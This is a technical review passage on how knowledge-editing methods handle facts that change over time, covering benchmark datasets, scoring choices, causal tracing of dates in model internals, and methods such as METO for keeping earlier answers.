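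WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory, instead preserved the older answers but added almost no new ones. Liu and colleagues print its answers to five questions about who was the richest person on different dates in 2024. It answered Elon Musk each time, which was right for two of the dates. They attribute this to later edits overwriting earlier ones. However, WISE's scores are so close to the unedited Llama's that Llama may have answered Musk before the edits too, and they don't print the unedited model's answers.

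LoRA shows the clearest trade-off of the four. The model learned most of the new facts, but its correct answers about the past fell from 51 to 39. The loss is real but far smaller than AToKe's scores would suggest.

Huang and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-J and the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Their main experiments don't repeat AToKe either, because they gave ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both the earlier and the new fact to write. But they also tested the unedited models. On dated questions about earlier answers in TimeConflict, Llama 3 got 15.7% right and GPT-J only 7.4%. TimeConflict includes facts that the models may never have known, so these aren't the missing AToKe figures. But they show that accuracy can be low before any edit, which is why the missing figures matter.

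A smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues comes closer to testing an ordinary edit on its own. They took 100 facts from CounterFact and gave each an invented change in 2027. For example, the architect William Hardy Wilson becomes a journalist from that year on. For each fact, they searched for a vector that would make Llama 3 give the new answer, without requiring it to keep the earlier one. They then inserted this vector at the subject's last token in one layer while the model was running. The search resembles the one for a value in ROME, but they didn't write the result into the weights.

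| Vector inserted | New answer for the later period | Earlier answer for the earlier period | New answer with no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 92% | 10% |
| Optimised for the new answer only | 100% | 2% | 97% |
| Random, of the same length | 19% | 82% | 12% |

With the vector for the new answer in place, Llama almost completely stopped giving the earlier answer, even though the prompt asked about the time before 2027. The random vector had a much smaller effect, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the loss.

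This experiment also shows that a model can stop giving an earlier answer without that answer being erased. The weights stayed the same, so whatever Llama had learned about Wilson's work as an architect was still there. The inserted vector kept the model from using it, and without the vector the earlier answer was available again. An actual edit writes such a change into the weights permanently and can do other damage, but a wrong answer about the past doesn't by itself prove that the model no longer contains the right one.

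## How should an edit to a dated fact be tested?

Whether an editing method appears to work on dated facts depends heavily on the test. AToKe has no score for the unedited model, and most of its facts are about footballers. Newer datasets fix some of these problems but have others.

### Three datasets

| Dataset | Size | Relations | Dates recorded | Questions about earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
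| MTKE | 17,060 fact chains | 44 | Day, month or year | Yes |
| TimeConflict | 22,708 records | 24 | Day | Yes |
| MQuAKE-T | 96 distinct edits in 1,825 test items | Political offices | None | No |

Zhao and colleagues drew the facts for MTKE from four existing collections, keeping relations that last for a while and leaving out one-off events. The test cases are split into two sets, one where the earlier and new facts have equally precise dates and one where the precision differs. No relation makes up more than a third of either set, so a single kind of fact can't dominate the scores as it does in AToKe.

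Zhao and colleagues then kept only the cases in which GPT-J knew the earlier fact under every wording and the new one under none, the same strict check that so few AToKe cases had passed. This reduced the first set from 6,873 cases to 467 and the second from 6,347 to 362. The remaining cases are good for measuring loss because GPT-J clearly knew the earlier answers. But with so few cases, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The remaining facts are also ones GPT-J knows unusually well, and filtering for another model would leave a different set of cases.

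Huang and colleagues built TimeConflict from Wikidata facts that changed after 1 January 2023. Each record pairs a new object with the one it replaced and has a real and a fictional version. In the real version, Olivia Chow follows John Tory as mayor of Toronto. In the fictional version, the new mayor is Thomas Müller, a name picked at random from the objects of the same relation.

Three relations (employer, position held and sports team) make up about 72% of TimeConflict but only 43% of the 1,000-record sample used in the main experiments, because the sample includes nearly all the records for rare relations. For example, it includes all 66 records about heads of state. The records contain exact days, but the main experiments use only years.

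MQuAKE-T, the part of *MQuAKE* (2023) that covers real changes, uses questions that take two or more steps to test whether an edit carries over to other facts. After an edit to the British prime minister, for example, the model should also give a new answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) reports that MQuAKE-T has 1,825 items. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, count 96 non-overlapping edits, so each edit appears in 19 items on average. The answer to every question should change after the edit, so MQuAKE-T can't show what happens to earlier answers.

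### Which answer is right on the day of a change?

MTKE's sample answer for 20 January 2025 is Biden, although the dataset's own intervals make Trump president that day. Scoring by the sample would penalize a model that applied the intervals correctly and reward one that was a day behind. Either name is defensible on the day of a handover, so the dataset needs a fixed rule for such days. For a model edited with years only, the sample lists "Temporal Confusion" instead of a name, so there is no answer to score.

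One workable rule is to treat the date in a question as a period [*a*, *b*), whether it is a day, a month or a year, and to accept every object whose own interval overlaps that period:

$$A(s,r,[a,b))=\{\,o : (s,r,o,t_{\text{start}},t_{\text{end}})\in K,\;\; t_{\text{start}}<b,\;\; t_{\text{end}}>a\,\}$$

An empty end date counts as later than any *a*. Only Trump qualifies for 20 January 2025, but both Biden and Trump qualify for the year 2025. A question that accepts both is almost useless as a test of history, because a model that always answers "Donald Trump" would pass it. Tests of whether an earlier answer survives should therefore use dates well inside an interval, such as 2023 for Biden. Boundary dates are useful for separately testing how precisely a model connects a fact with its dates.

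### Retained and re-taught history

An edited model that names John Tory as the mayor of Toronto in 2020 may be giving an earlier answer that it already knew (retained history) or one that it got from the edit (re-taught history).

High scores for earlier answers on TimeConflict mostly reflect answers taught during editing, rather than knowledge the model kept. Huang and colleagues gave methods such as AlphaEdit both the earlier and the later fact to write, and their own method, PRISM Edit, also trains on the earlier answer. GPT-J answered 7.4% of the dated questions about earlier answers correctly before any edit and 98.1% after AlphaEdit. At least 90.7 of those 98.1 percentage points therefore come from questions it got wrong before the edit, although the edited score alone would look like almost perfect preservation.

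The two averages also limit how much history the model can have retained. If *u* is the share of right answers before the edit and *h* the share after it, the share that was right both times must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;u+h-1)\;\le\;\text{right both times}\;\le\;\min(u,h)$$

For GPT-J, this gives between 5.5% and 7.4%. For Llama 3, which went from 15.7% to 49.6% with AlphaEdit, it gives between 0% and 15.7%. These averages therefore don't rule out that Llama 3 lost every earlier answer it had known and learned a different set from the edits. Only a comparison of individual records can settle this:

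| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the edit** | Still available | Lost |
| **Wrong before the edit** | Gained | Still wrong |

The retention rate is the proportion of answers in the top row that are still right after the edit. MTKE's filter keeps only cases that belong in this row. But if the edit contained the earlier answer, even a case in the top left cell may not show retention, because the edit could have overwritten the answer and then taught it again. A clean test of retention has to leave the earlier answer out of the edit.

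Whether an answer comes from the edit or from what the model already knew matters for facts that the edit doesn't mention, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to know who was mayor in 2020. The Toronto edit supplies Tory's name but not the names of earlier mayors, so the model can still name them only if the editing method preserves its existing knowledge. TimeConflict has only one earlier answer per record, so a method could damage what the model knew about every mayor before Tory without lowering its score.

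### When the model already knows the new answer

A test is contaminated when a model's training data already contain the answers, which leaves little new information for an edit to add. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, put MQuAKE-T's useful life at 2021 to 2023, because newer models have already learned changes such as the one from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.

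Li and colleagues tested two newer models before any edit. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 7 billion weights, gave the new answer to 60.8% of the two-step questions and 64.0% of the three-step questions. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, did so for 52.3% and 59.5%. The scoring is generous, since it counts a question as correct if the model answers any one of three wordings correctly. But under the same rule, both models scored only 1.5% on two-step questions about MQuAKE's invented changes, so generous scoring can't explain the high figures.

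These are the two-step scores before and after AlphaEdit, in per cent:

| Model | Changes | Unedited | After AlphaEdit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | Real | 60.8 | 44.3 | −16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Invented | 1.5 | 31.3 | +29.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | Real | 52.3 | 54.8 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Invented | 1.5 | 14.0 | +12.5 |

AlphaEdit raised both models' scores on the invented changes, but on the real changes it lowered Qwen's score considerably and barely raised Llama's. The edited scores alone would suggest that AlphaEdit handles real changes better, because both models score higher on them than on invented changes after editing.

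Contamination can also make a method look better at preserving history than it is. If a model has already learned about both Tory and Chow, an edit only has to change the model slightly to make it answer "Chow", so it probably disturbs the answer about Tory less than an edit that adds a new fact would.

### Newer facts, invented successors or a fictional future

The obvious remedy is to use newer facts. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AKEW*, considered MQuAKE-T too small and repetitive, and collected 1,067 real changes since April 2021 with their start and end dates. They can rerun the collection with a later starting month. But their collection program pairs the latest object with the one that held just before April 2021 and skips any in between. Its record for the British prime minister goes from Johnson to Sunak, omitting Liz Truss, who held the office from 6 September to 25 October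 2022. A test built on this record would have the wrong answer to "Who was prime minister before Sunak?"

Newer facts also soon end up in models' training data. Wu and colleagues noted that two of the models they tested, Mistral and Vicuna, had already been trained on data from after April 2021. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CRAFT, a dataset of real changes that is meant to keep evolving. Regular updates keep a test current, but Zheng and colleagues point out that they are costly and make it harder to compare models with different cutoffs. Scores from 2024 and 2026, for example, would be based on different questions.

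Inventing the successor avoids most of this. On TimeConflict's dated questions about the current answer, unedited Llama 3 scored 9.5% with real successors and 1.6% with fictional ones. Contamination explains only part of this gap. GPT-J dates from 2021, so its training data can't cover changes that happened in 2023 or later, yet it scored 5.1% with real successors and 1.2% with fictional ones. Some real successors must be easy to guess, perhaps because the model already associates them with the subject.

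A random, fictional successor is harder to guess than the real one and may also be harder to edit into the model. After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 gave the current answer to 43.6% of dated questions when the successor was real, but only 16.0% when it was fictional. Its score for earlier answers hardly differed (49.6% and 48.8%). Testing with fictional successors therefore makes AlphaEdit look much worse at updating a fact, but about the same at supplying its history.

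Invented facts can also clash with what a model has learned. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an edit moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which makes it unclear how the model should answer a question about who might win the European football championship. When they trained Llama 3.1 on edits to similarly well-known facts, it correctly answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts. An invented mayor causes less trouble because mayors do change. But a model with a cutoff after July 2023 has learned that Chow took office that month, so an edit that puts Thomas Müller in office instead contradicts what it learned about the past.

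Moving the change into the future avoids this clash. Huang and colleagues do this in their dated version of CounterFact, where the invented changes happen in 2027, but they also expect the new answer when a question has no date. If an undated question about William Hardy Wilson's occupation is asked in December 2026, the right answer is still architect, even for a model that has learned he will become a journalist in 2027. Adding to the prompt the date on which the question is supposedly asked would solve this problem.

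Zheng and colleagues invented whole events for their dataset ParallelEvents, which contains 47,748 new facts about 41 events between 2030 and 2035, including elections, tournaments, disasters and economic crises. In one event, Typhoon Kael strikes Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa. Language models drafted the events based on real ones in Wikidata and kept details already known, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. Human checkers then looked for contradictions, such as two disasters at the same place and time, and edited about 35% of the entities.

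No model trained before ParallelEvents was published can have learned about its events, and few of the events contradict established facts. Later models may still learn them, because the dataset itself can end up in training data. Its questions cover single facts, chains of facts and the likely consequences of an event. The bigger limitation for dated facts is that none of these questions test whether a model can still recall what was true before the event. ParallelEvents is therefore a good test of learning new facts, but it can't replace MTKE or TimeConflict for testing recall of earlier ones.

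A better test of history would start from a real earlier answer that the unedited model reliably gives. It would then add a plausible invented successor with a future start date, and state the date in every question. None of these datasets does all of this.

### Two scores called temporal consistency

Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both report a score called temporal consistency, but they calculate it differently. Huang and colleagues use joint accuracy, the share of facts for which the model correctly answers the dated questions about both the current and the earlier answer.

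For Zhao and colleagues, it is the share of correctly dated answers among those that name either object. Let *o* be the earlier object, *t* its period, and *o** and *t** the new object and its period. If C(*o*@*t*) is the number of times the model names *o* when asked about *t*, then

$$\text{TC}=\frac{C(o@t)+C(o^{*}@t^{*})}{C(o@t)+C(o@t^{*})+C(o^{*}@t)+C(o^{*}@t^{*})}$$

Temporal consistency in MTKE excludes answers that name neither the earlier object nor the current one. Suppose a model is asked 200 questions about 100 facts, one for each period. It gives the right earlier answer for three facts, the right current answer for two other facts, and an unrelated name for the remaining 195 questions. Its temporal consistency is 5/5, or 100%, because all five answers that named one of the two objects named the right one for the period. Its joint accuracy is zero, because it didn't get both questions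 right for any fact.

Zhao and colleagues correct for this with a second score, the share of all answers that name either object. In the example, that is 5/200, or 2.5%. They take the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low whenever either score is low. Here it is 4.9%, a much fairer description of the model.

The harmonic score still can't distinguish some very different models. These are further examples with the same 200 questions, in per cent:

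| Answers | MTKE's temporal consistency | Answers naming either object | Harmonic score | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new object every time | 50 | 100 | 66.7 | 0 |
| The right current answer for 50 facts, the right earlier answer for the other 50, otherwise unrelated names | 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Both right answers for 50 facts, otherwise unrelated names | 100 | 50 | 66.7 | 50 |

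In the first row, the edit has completely overwritten the past. In the last, half the facts have a full history. Both rows have the same harmonic score, although the two scores it combines differ. The models in the second and third rows match on both of those scores and differ only in joint accuracy.

The published harmonic scores also don't seem to fit the published accuracies. If *a* is the overall share of right answers, the formula can't give less than 2*a*/(1 + *a*). On the MTKE cases with equally precise dates, SPIKE has an accuracy of 84.37% for current answers and 85.01% for earlier ones, which implies a harmonic score of at least 91%, but Zhao and colleagues report 79.26%. Either the accuracies and the harmonic score come from different questions or different ways of matching answers, or one of them is wrong. The paper doesn't define the accuracies, so it is hard to say which.

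Joint accuracy also depends on the wording of the questions. With GRACE, GPT-J reached 100% joint accuracy on the real version of TimeConflict, but Huang and colleagues calculate this score only from the original prompts. When they reworded the questions, GPT-J with GRACE gave just 4.4% of the current answers and 4.4% of the earlier ones, the same as without GRACE. A joint score for reworded questions would have shown this failure directly.

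### Probabilities or generated text?

CounterFact's original scoring compares the probabilities of two answers. Asked who was US president in 2023, a model might give Biden a probability of 2%, Trump 1% and somebody else 60%. This would count as correct because Biden's probability is higher than Trump's, although a user would most likely see the third name. Huang and colleagues instead have the model write its answer and check whether the text contains the right name.

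Some tests use teacher forcing, which checks the right answer one token at a time and gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step. If the right answer is "Olivia Chow" and the model would have started with "John", the test still supplies "Olivia" before checking whether the model continues with "Chow", which is then much easier. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared teacher forcing with free generation, where the model continues from its own words. Every method scored lower under free generation, and the weaker methods lost the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a main measure for this reason.

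The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Zhao and colleagues also measured how much probability the earlier answers lost through editing. On the MTKE cases with equally precise dates, the average loss was 1.44 percentage points for ROME with METO and 2.08 for SPIKE, so ROME with METO preserved history slightly better by this measure. Its accuracy, however, was far lower (19.06% against 85.01% for SPIKE). A possible explanation is that GPT-J gave many earlier answers a low probability before the edit, barely enough to rank first. Such an answer has little probability to lose, but it can easily drop to second place when an edit makes the new answer more likely.

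Free-text answers are also hard to grade. A model may write "Joseph Biden" where the answer key has "Joe Biden", so Zhao and colleagues compiled lists of alternative names. Searching an answer for the right name can also be too lenient. "Olivia Chow succeeded John Tory" would count as correct for the mayor of Toronto in both 2020 and 2024, unless the test cuts answers short or rejects those that name both mayors.

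Li and colleagues use a second language model to judge the whole answer, which also lets them detect outputs that give the new answer and then retract it. The second model can misjudge an answer too, so someone should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

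## How does a model connect a fact with a date, and why do edits miss the connection?

A language model can hold several answers for the same subject and relation, and the date in a question helps determine which one it gives. In the models studied, which mostly have 7 or 8 billion weights, the date takes effect partly at the subject's name and partly at the end of the question. An ordinary locate-and-edit method attaches one new answer to the subject's name, using a key that contains little or no information about the date. The edit therefore pushes the model towards the new answer about as strongly whatever year the question names.

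### Can a model hold several dated answers?

Training text mixes old and new facts, often without indicating when each was true. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) expected that a model trained on some text that has LeBron James playing for the Cavaliers and other text that has him playing for the Lakers might have low confidence in both answers. They also expected that a model might fail to learn facts from years that the text barely covers.

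To measure this, the researchers built TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank questions about nine relations. Each question is tied to a year from 2010 to 2020. For example, the blank after "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should be filled with Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. The researchers trained two copies of T5, an older type of model that fills gaps in text, on news from 2010 to 2018. One copy was trained on the text alone, and the other on the same text with the year in front of each example, as in "year: 2014".

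On questions about those years, the copy with dates scored 29.6 and the copy without dates scored 28.1, where 100 means perfect word overlap with the right answers. The gain is small, but the errors fit the explanation. When only the copy with dates was right, the copy without dates had often named whoever was most prominent over the whole period.

Newer models learn some of these links without date labels, but the links are patchy. *CHROKNOWLEDGE* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models year by year with a dataset called ChroKnowBench, and counted a fact as known only if the model was right for every year. Models were right about many facts for only some of the years. For example, one model correctly placed the footballer Nana Akwasi Asare at FC Utrecht in 2010 and 2012 but put him at FC Groningen in 2011. Accuracy also fell for recent years, as expected near a knowledge cutoff.

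Park and colleagues tried to repair such gaps by adding the answers for neighbouring years to the prompt. For general facts, this raised the share of known facts by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the object had stayed the same, but by only 0.4 points when it had changed. If the object is the same in the neighbouring years, the model can copy it from the prompt. If the object changes, the model has to connect each object with the right years, and the added answers rarely helped when that connection was missing.

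### Tracing the subject and the date

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to decide where ROME should edit, can also show where the date takes effect. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "In 2023, the president of the United States was". The first run is clean. The second adds noise to "2023", which makes "Joe Biden" less likely. The third keeps the noise but restores one value from the clean run, such as the MLP's output at "States" in layer 4.

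The difference between the last two runs is the indirect effect (IE) of the restored value:

$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Joe Biden})-P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Joe Biden})$$

Researchers repeat the third run for every token, layer and type of block, and average the results over many facts. The effect is large when restoring a single value does much to repair the answer. A small effect doesn't prove that the value is irrelevant, because the same information may also reach the answer by other paths.

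Huang and colleagues applied this to about 500 dated facts that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered correctly. They added noise to the subject in some runs and to the date in others, which separates the two paths.

When noise was added to the subject, the MLP output with the largest effect was at the subject's last token in layer 4. Restoring it raised the probability of the right answer by 0.549. This agrees with the hypothesis behind ROME that early or middle MLP blocks retrieve facts about the subject. When noise was added to the date, restoring MLP outputs at the subject had almost no effect, but restoring attention at the prompt's last token helped, with a peak effect of 0.356 in layer 10. Information about the subject reached the last token later, at around layer 16.

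They also used cosine similarity to compare the hidden states for the same subject under an earlier and a later date. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At the subject's last token, the similarity stayed at 0.97 or above in layers 4 to 8, the layers they edit. At the prompt's last token, it rose to about 0.82 in the middle layers and then fell to about 0.70.

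Huang and colleagues inferred from these results that the model works in two stages. The early layers retrieve a representation of the subject that hardly depends on the date, and later layers combine it with the date to produce the answer.

To test which part of the date's path the model needs, they blocked the last token from reading the date tokens in different layers. They did this on 100 CounterFact facts with invented changes in 2027, after editing the model with their own method, PRISM Edit. Accuracy is in per cent:

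| Layers blocked | Current answer, dated | Earlier answer, dated | Joint accuracy | Current answer, undated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 92 | 74 | 76 |
| 2–8 | 30 | 66 | 23 | 76 |
| 9–15 | 79 | 92 | 74 | 76 |
| 16–31 | 83 | 89 | 73 | 76 |

Blocking layers 2 to 8 greatly reduced joint accuracy, while blocking the later layers barely reduced it. The last column is for undated prompts, which contain no date tokens to block, so it would stay constant in any case. It therefore doesn't support Huang and colleagues' reading that the block left the edit itself intact.

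Blocking those layers must have had some effect besides removing the model's access to the date. A model that had lost only the date should treat every question as undated and mostly give the new answer, which would keep the first score near 76% and lower the second. In the second row, the model instead became much worse at giving the new answer and still gave the earlier one in two thirds of cases.

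The date's effect peaked at layer 10, which is also odd because blocking layers 9 to 15 made no difference. One possible explanation is that information about the date has already spread to other words in the prompt by layer 9, and the block doesn't stop it from passing from those words to the last token.

### Attention heads that respond to dates

Each attention block has several heads, which work in parallel and can each read from different earlier tokens. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that matter only for dated facts. They removed connections inside a model one at a time and kept those whose removal made the right answer less likely. They then compared the remaining networks for dated facts, such as presidents of South Korea, with those for undated facts, such as what colour a fruit is inside. Two heads in Llama 2, in layers 15 and 18,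 appeared in nearly all the dated networks but in none of the undated ones. Park and colleagues call these temporal heads.

They then switched these heads off. The scores are the average probability of the right answer, in per cent, except for the general quiz TriviaQA, which they scored by word overlap:

| Model | Heads switched off | Dated facts | Undated facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
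| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 (7 billion) | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The damage is specific to dated facts but modest. Llama 2 kept about 86% of its score, so most of its ability to recall dated facts doesn't depend on these two heads alone. The heads also responded, though less strongly, to indirect dates such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't react only to numbers.

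Huang and colleagues cite temporal heads as support for an attention path that carries the date. But in Llama 3, Park and colleagues found the corresponding heads in layers 18 and 23, where blocking the last token's attention to the date had almost no effect. The two findings are compatible if those heads act at other tokens or get the date indirectly, through another token.

MLP blocks also process dates. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026), in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, replaced the MLP blocks of small models with wider, sparser copies whose individual units are easier to interpret. In the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2, they found 31 units in layers 4 to 7 that were active for every year they tested. Other units responded to particular years or to events, such as the coronavirus pandemic. When they reversed the activity of all 31 units,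 the model's answer to a dated question shifted towards the answer it gives when asked about the most recent case. Reversing 31 random units had almost no such effect.

### Steering a model's sense of time

If a model holds several answers, it may be possible to select one by changing its activations, the values it computes while running, rather than its weights. Park and colleagues recorded a temporal head's output on prompts where Llama 2 answered correctly for a given year. They then added that output at the date's position in a prompt where the model answered incorrectly for the same year. In their example, this changed the answer from Vladimir Putin to the correct one, Dmitry Medvedev.

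Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, steered Llama 2 toward a chosen year when it answered questions about the present. They ran a short text such as "2022" through the model, copied the activations from one or more layers, multiplied them by a constant and added them to the activations for the question. In some versions, they also subtracted the activations for the word "recent". Asked for the current prime minister of Japan, the 7-billion-parameter model answered Yoshihide Suga without steering and Fumio Kishida, who held the office in 2022, when steered to that year. On 1,000 questions chosen because Llama 2 could answer them fairly well, steering improved scores by up to 10 points over asking for the "current" answer, and by up to 5 points over naming the year in the prompt.

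Kishida's name must have been in the model already, because the added vector came from a year and not from a politician. A model that gives an outdated answer may therefore still contain the newer fact, and when it does, changing the weights may be unnecessary.

A model doesn't seem to have a single setting for the current year, though. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models what year it was and also gave them openings such as "In 2019 there" to see in which year the next verb switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Telling a model the year in its prompt changed its stated year in 94.6% of trials but the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7%. Weight edits could change either year, but changing one didn't reliably change the other.

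It is unclear which of these two years, if either, determines a model's answer to "Who is the president?" Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to infer the current year from models' factual answers, but didn't get a clear result. An editor therefore can't assume that a model that states the right year will answer undated questions for that year.

### Does the subject's vector contain the date?

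Huang and colleagues' explanation requires the subject's representation to be nearly independent of the date. A more recent experiment by Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), reported in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, contradicts part of this. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on TempLAMA. They kept only subjects and relations for which a model gave different, correct answers for at least two separate years, so the date must have affected the answers.

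One experiment used pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" and "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". The hidden state at the end of the name was copied from one run into the other, which would change nothing if that state didn't depend on the year. In all four models, the copied state made the answer for the year it came from more likely and the answer for the other prompt's year less likely. It barely affected clubs from years in neither prompt.

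This change is mostly specific to the person or place. When Niwa and colleagues estimated a general "2010 instead of 2020" vector from other subjects and added it in place of the specific change, it recovered at most about a quarter of the effect.

They found a second path, in which information from the date goes directly to the last token and MLP blocks in the upper layers turn it into a preference for one answer. The effects of the two paths are roughly additive, and their relative size depends on the relation. For offices held, the path through the subject contributed 64% to 75% of the combined effect, compared with 20% to 46% for sports teams. AToKe, which consists mostly of facts about footballers, may therefore be a poor guide to how dates affect answers about presidents and mayors.

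The two studies agree more than they appear to. A cosine of 0.97 still allows a small difference that later layers can use. Copying the subject's state also had its greatest effect in the middle layers, whereas Huang and colleagues edit Llama 3 in layers 4 to 8. Much of the information about the date may reach the subject's state only after the edited layers.

The two studies disagree about the layers in which the last token needs to read the date directly. Niwa and colleagues found that blocking this had little effect in the earliest layers and a clear effect from the middle layers onwards, which is nearly the reverse of the table above. Their result is the better guide to how an unedited model works, because they used real facts that the models already knew. Huang and colleagues used invented changes and a model that the edit had trained to give different answers for different dates.

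### Can an edit at the subject separate two dates?

Huang and colleagues argue that no edit at the subject can give different results for different dates. Let k₁ be the subject's key when the prompt names 2023 and k₂ its key when the prompt names 2025. An edit adds Δ*W* to the MLP's second matrix, so it changes the block's output by Δ*W*k₁ for one date and Δ*W*k₂ for the other. The difference between these two changes has a limit:

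$$\lVert \Delta W k_1-\Delta W k_2\rVert=\lVert \Delta W(k_1-k_2)\rVert\le\lVert \Delta W\rVert\,\lVert k_1-k_2\rVert$$

The bars around a vector denote its length, and ‖Δ*W*‖ is the largest factor by which Δ*W* can stretch any vector. If the two keys are identical, the right-hand side is zero and the edit has the same effect for both dates. Huang and colleagues treat the distance between the keys as approximately zero and call this a geometric limit that better optimisation cannot overcome.

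The inequality is correct, but the measured similarity doesn't make the distance zero. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine *c*,

$$\lVert k_1-k_2\rVert=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

With *c* = 0.97, this is the square root of 0.06, or about 0.24. The vectors are almost a quarter of their own length apart. The inequality can also be turned round to give the smallest weight change that produces a wanted difference between the two outputs:

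| Cosine between the keys | Distance | Smallest weight change per unit of difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 0.97 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | Impossible |

At a similarity of 0.97, an edit can still separate the dates, but it needs a weight change at least four times as large as the desired difference. Larger changes are more likely to disturb other facts.

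An ordinary edit doesn't try to separate the two dates, and it affects them much more similarly than the limit requires. In a simplified version of ROME that leaves the matrix *C* out of the formula, an edit made for k₁ also applies to k₂ at 97% of its strength. The real *C* will change that figure, but the simplified case explains why an edit meant for 2025 can apply almost fully to 2023 as well.

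The 0.97 may not apply to keys, because it describes hidden states. The MLP computes keys from hidden states using its first matrix and a nonlinear function, which can enlarge or remove a difference. Suppose the hidden states for two dates are (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98. If the matrix drops the first number, and one unit responds to positive values of the second number and another unit to negative values, the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0. If the matrix drops the second number instead, the keys are identical. Settling the question would require measuring the keys for each fact in the layers that the edit changes.

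Neither ROME nor Huang and colleagues' method includes the date when calculating an edit key. Edits for 2023 and 2025 would therefore share one key, even if the model's own keys for those years were easy to tell apart.

A model can keep both answers even with a shared key, because the inequality limits only the edited layer's output, which later layers can still combine with the date. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with inserted vectors, a vector optimised only for the new answer almost eliminated the earlier one, but a vector optimised for both gave the right answer to all three kinds of prompt in 98% of cases. AlphaEdit also reached 95.3% joint accuracy on GPT-J when given both answers to write. The date-blind key therefore explains why the edit affects questions about the past, but the earlier answer disappears mainly because the ordinary search for a value never requires the model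 to keep it.

### Why word order matters

In these models, information flows only forwards through the text. Compare two ways of asking for the same fact:

- "In 2023, the president of the United States was"
- "Who was president of the United States in 2023?"

In the first prompt, the date comes before "United States", so attention can carry it into the subject's vector. In the second, the date comes after the subject, so the model computes the vector at "States" from "Who was president of the United States" alone. Replacing 2023 with 2025 therefore leaves that vector unchanged in every layer. The keys for the two dates are identical (cosine 1), so no weight edit can produce different outputs for the two dates at that token. Any difference in the answer must arise at later tokens.

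The main experiments put the date before the subject, so the model can use the date when it processes the subject. AToKe's dated prompts begin with a time period, such as "From 1937 to 1947", and Park and colleagues and Niwa and colleagues also put the date first. People often put the date last, so an edit that distinguishes dates at the subject could pass a test that starts with "In 2023" but fail when a user adds "in 2023" at the end.

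Niwa and colleagues didn't test sentences in which the date comes after the subject. Their way of measuring works only if the answer comes last, and putting the date there would have required either a different construction or a sentence that is rare in English. They suggest repeating the experiment in a language where both orders are natural.

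## Can the old and the new answer both be written into the weights?

An edit can write both the old and the new answer into a model's weights, but how often this works depends heavily on the model. On GPT-J, two methods get both answers right for more than 95% of the facts in TimeConflict. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the best method that changes the weights scores 37.4%.

### METO writes both facts with their dates

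The 2023 paper that introduced AToKe also proposed a remedy, METO (Multi-Editing with Time Objective). METO changes what an existing editing method, such as ROME or MEMIT, has to write. For the footballer Billy Wrigglesworth, it works like this:

1. **Find the answer the model holds now.** For GPT-J, this is Manchester United.
2. **Edit both facts, with their dates.** One edit teaches the model that Wrigglesworth played for Manchester United from 1937 to 1947, and another that he played for Southampton from 1947 to 1948.
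3. **Train the model to predict the dates.** The model also learns to give the years that belong to each club.

Yin and colleagues tested METO on GPT-J. These are the AToKe scores after one update, in per cent:

| Method | CES, alone | CES, with METO | HES, alone | HES, with METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.99 | 99.95 | 2.41 | 20.25 |
| MEMIT | 99.66 | 86.40 | 2.22 | 30.31 |

ROME and MEMIT both did far better on earlier answers with METO. MEMIT still failed about seven in ten questions about earlier answers, although the edit had just supplied those answers. ROME with METO got nearly every new answer right, so its joint accuracy must be almost the same as its HES, between 20.20% and 20.25%. MEMIT's joint accuracy could be anywhere from 16.71% to 30.31%, given its average scores on earlier and new answers.

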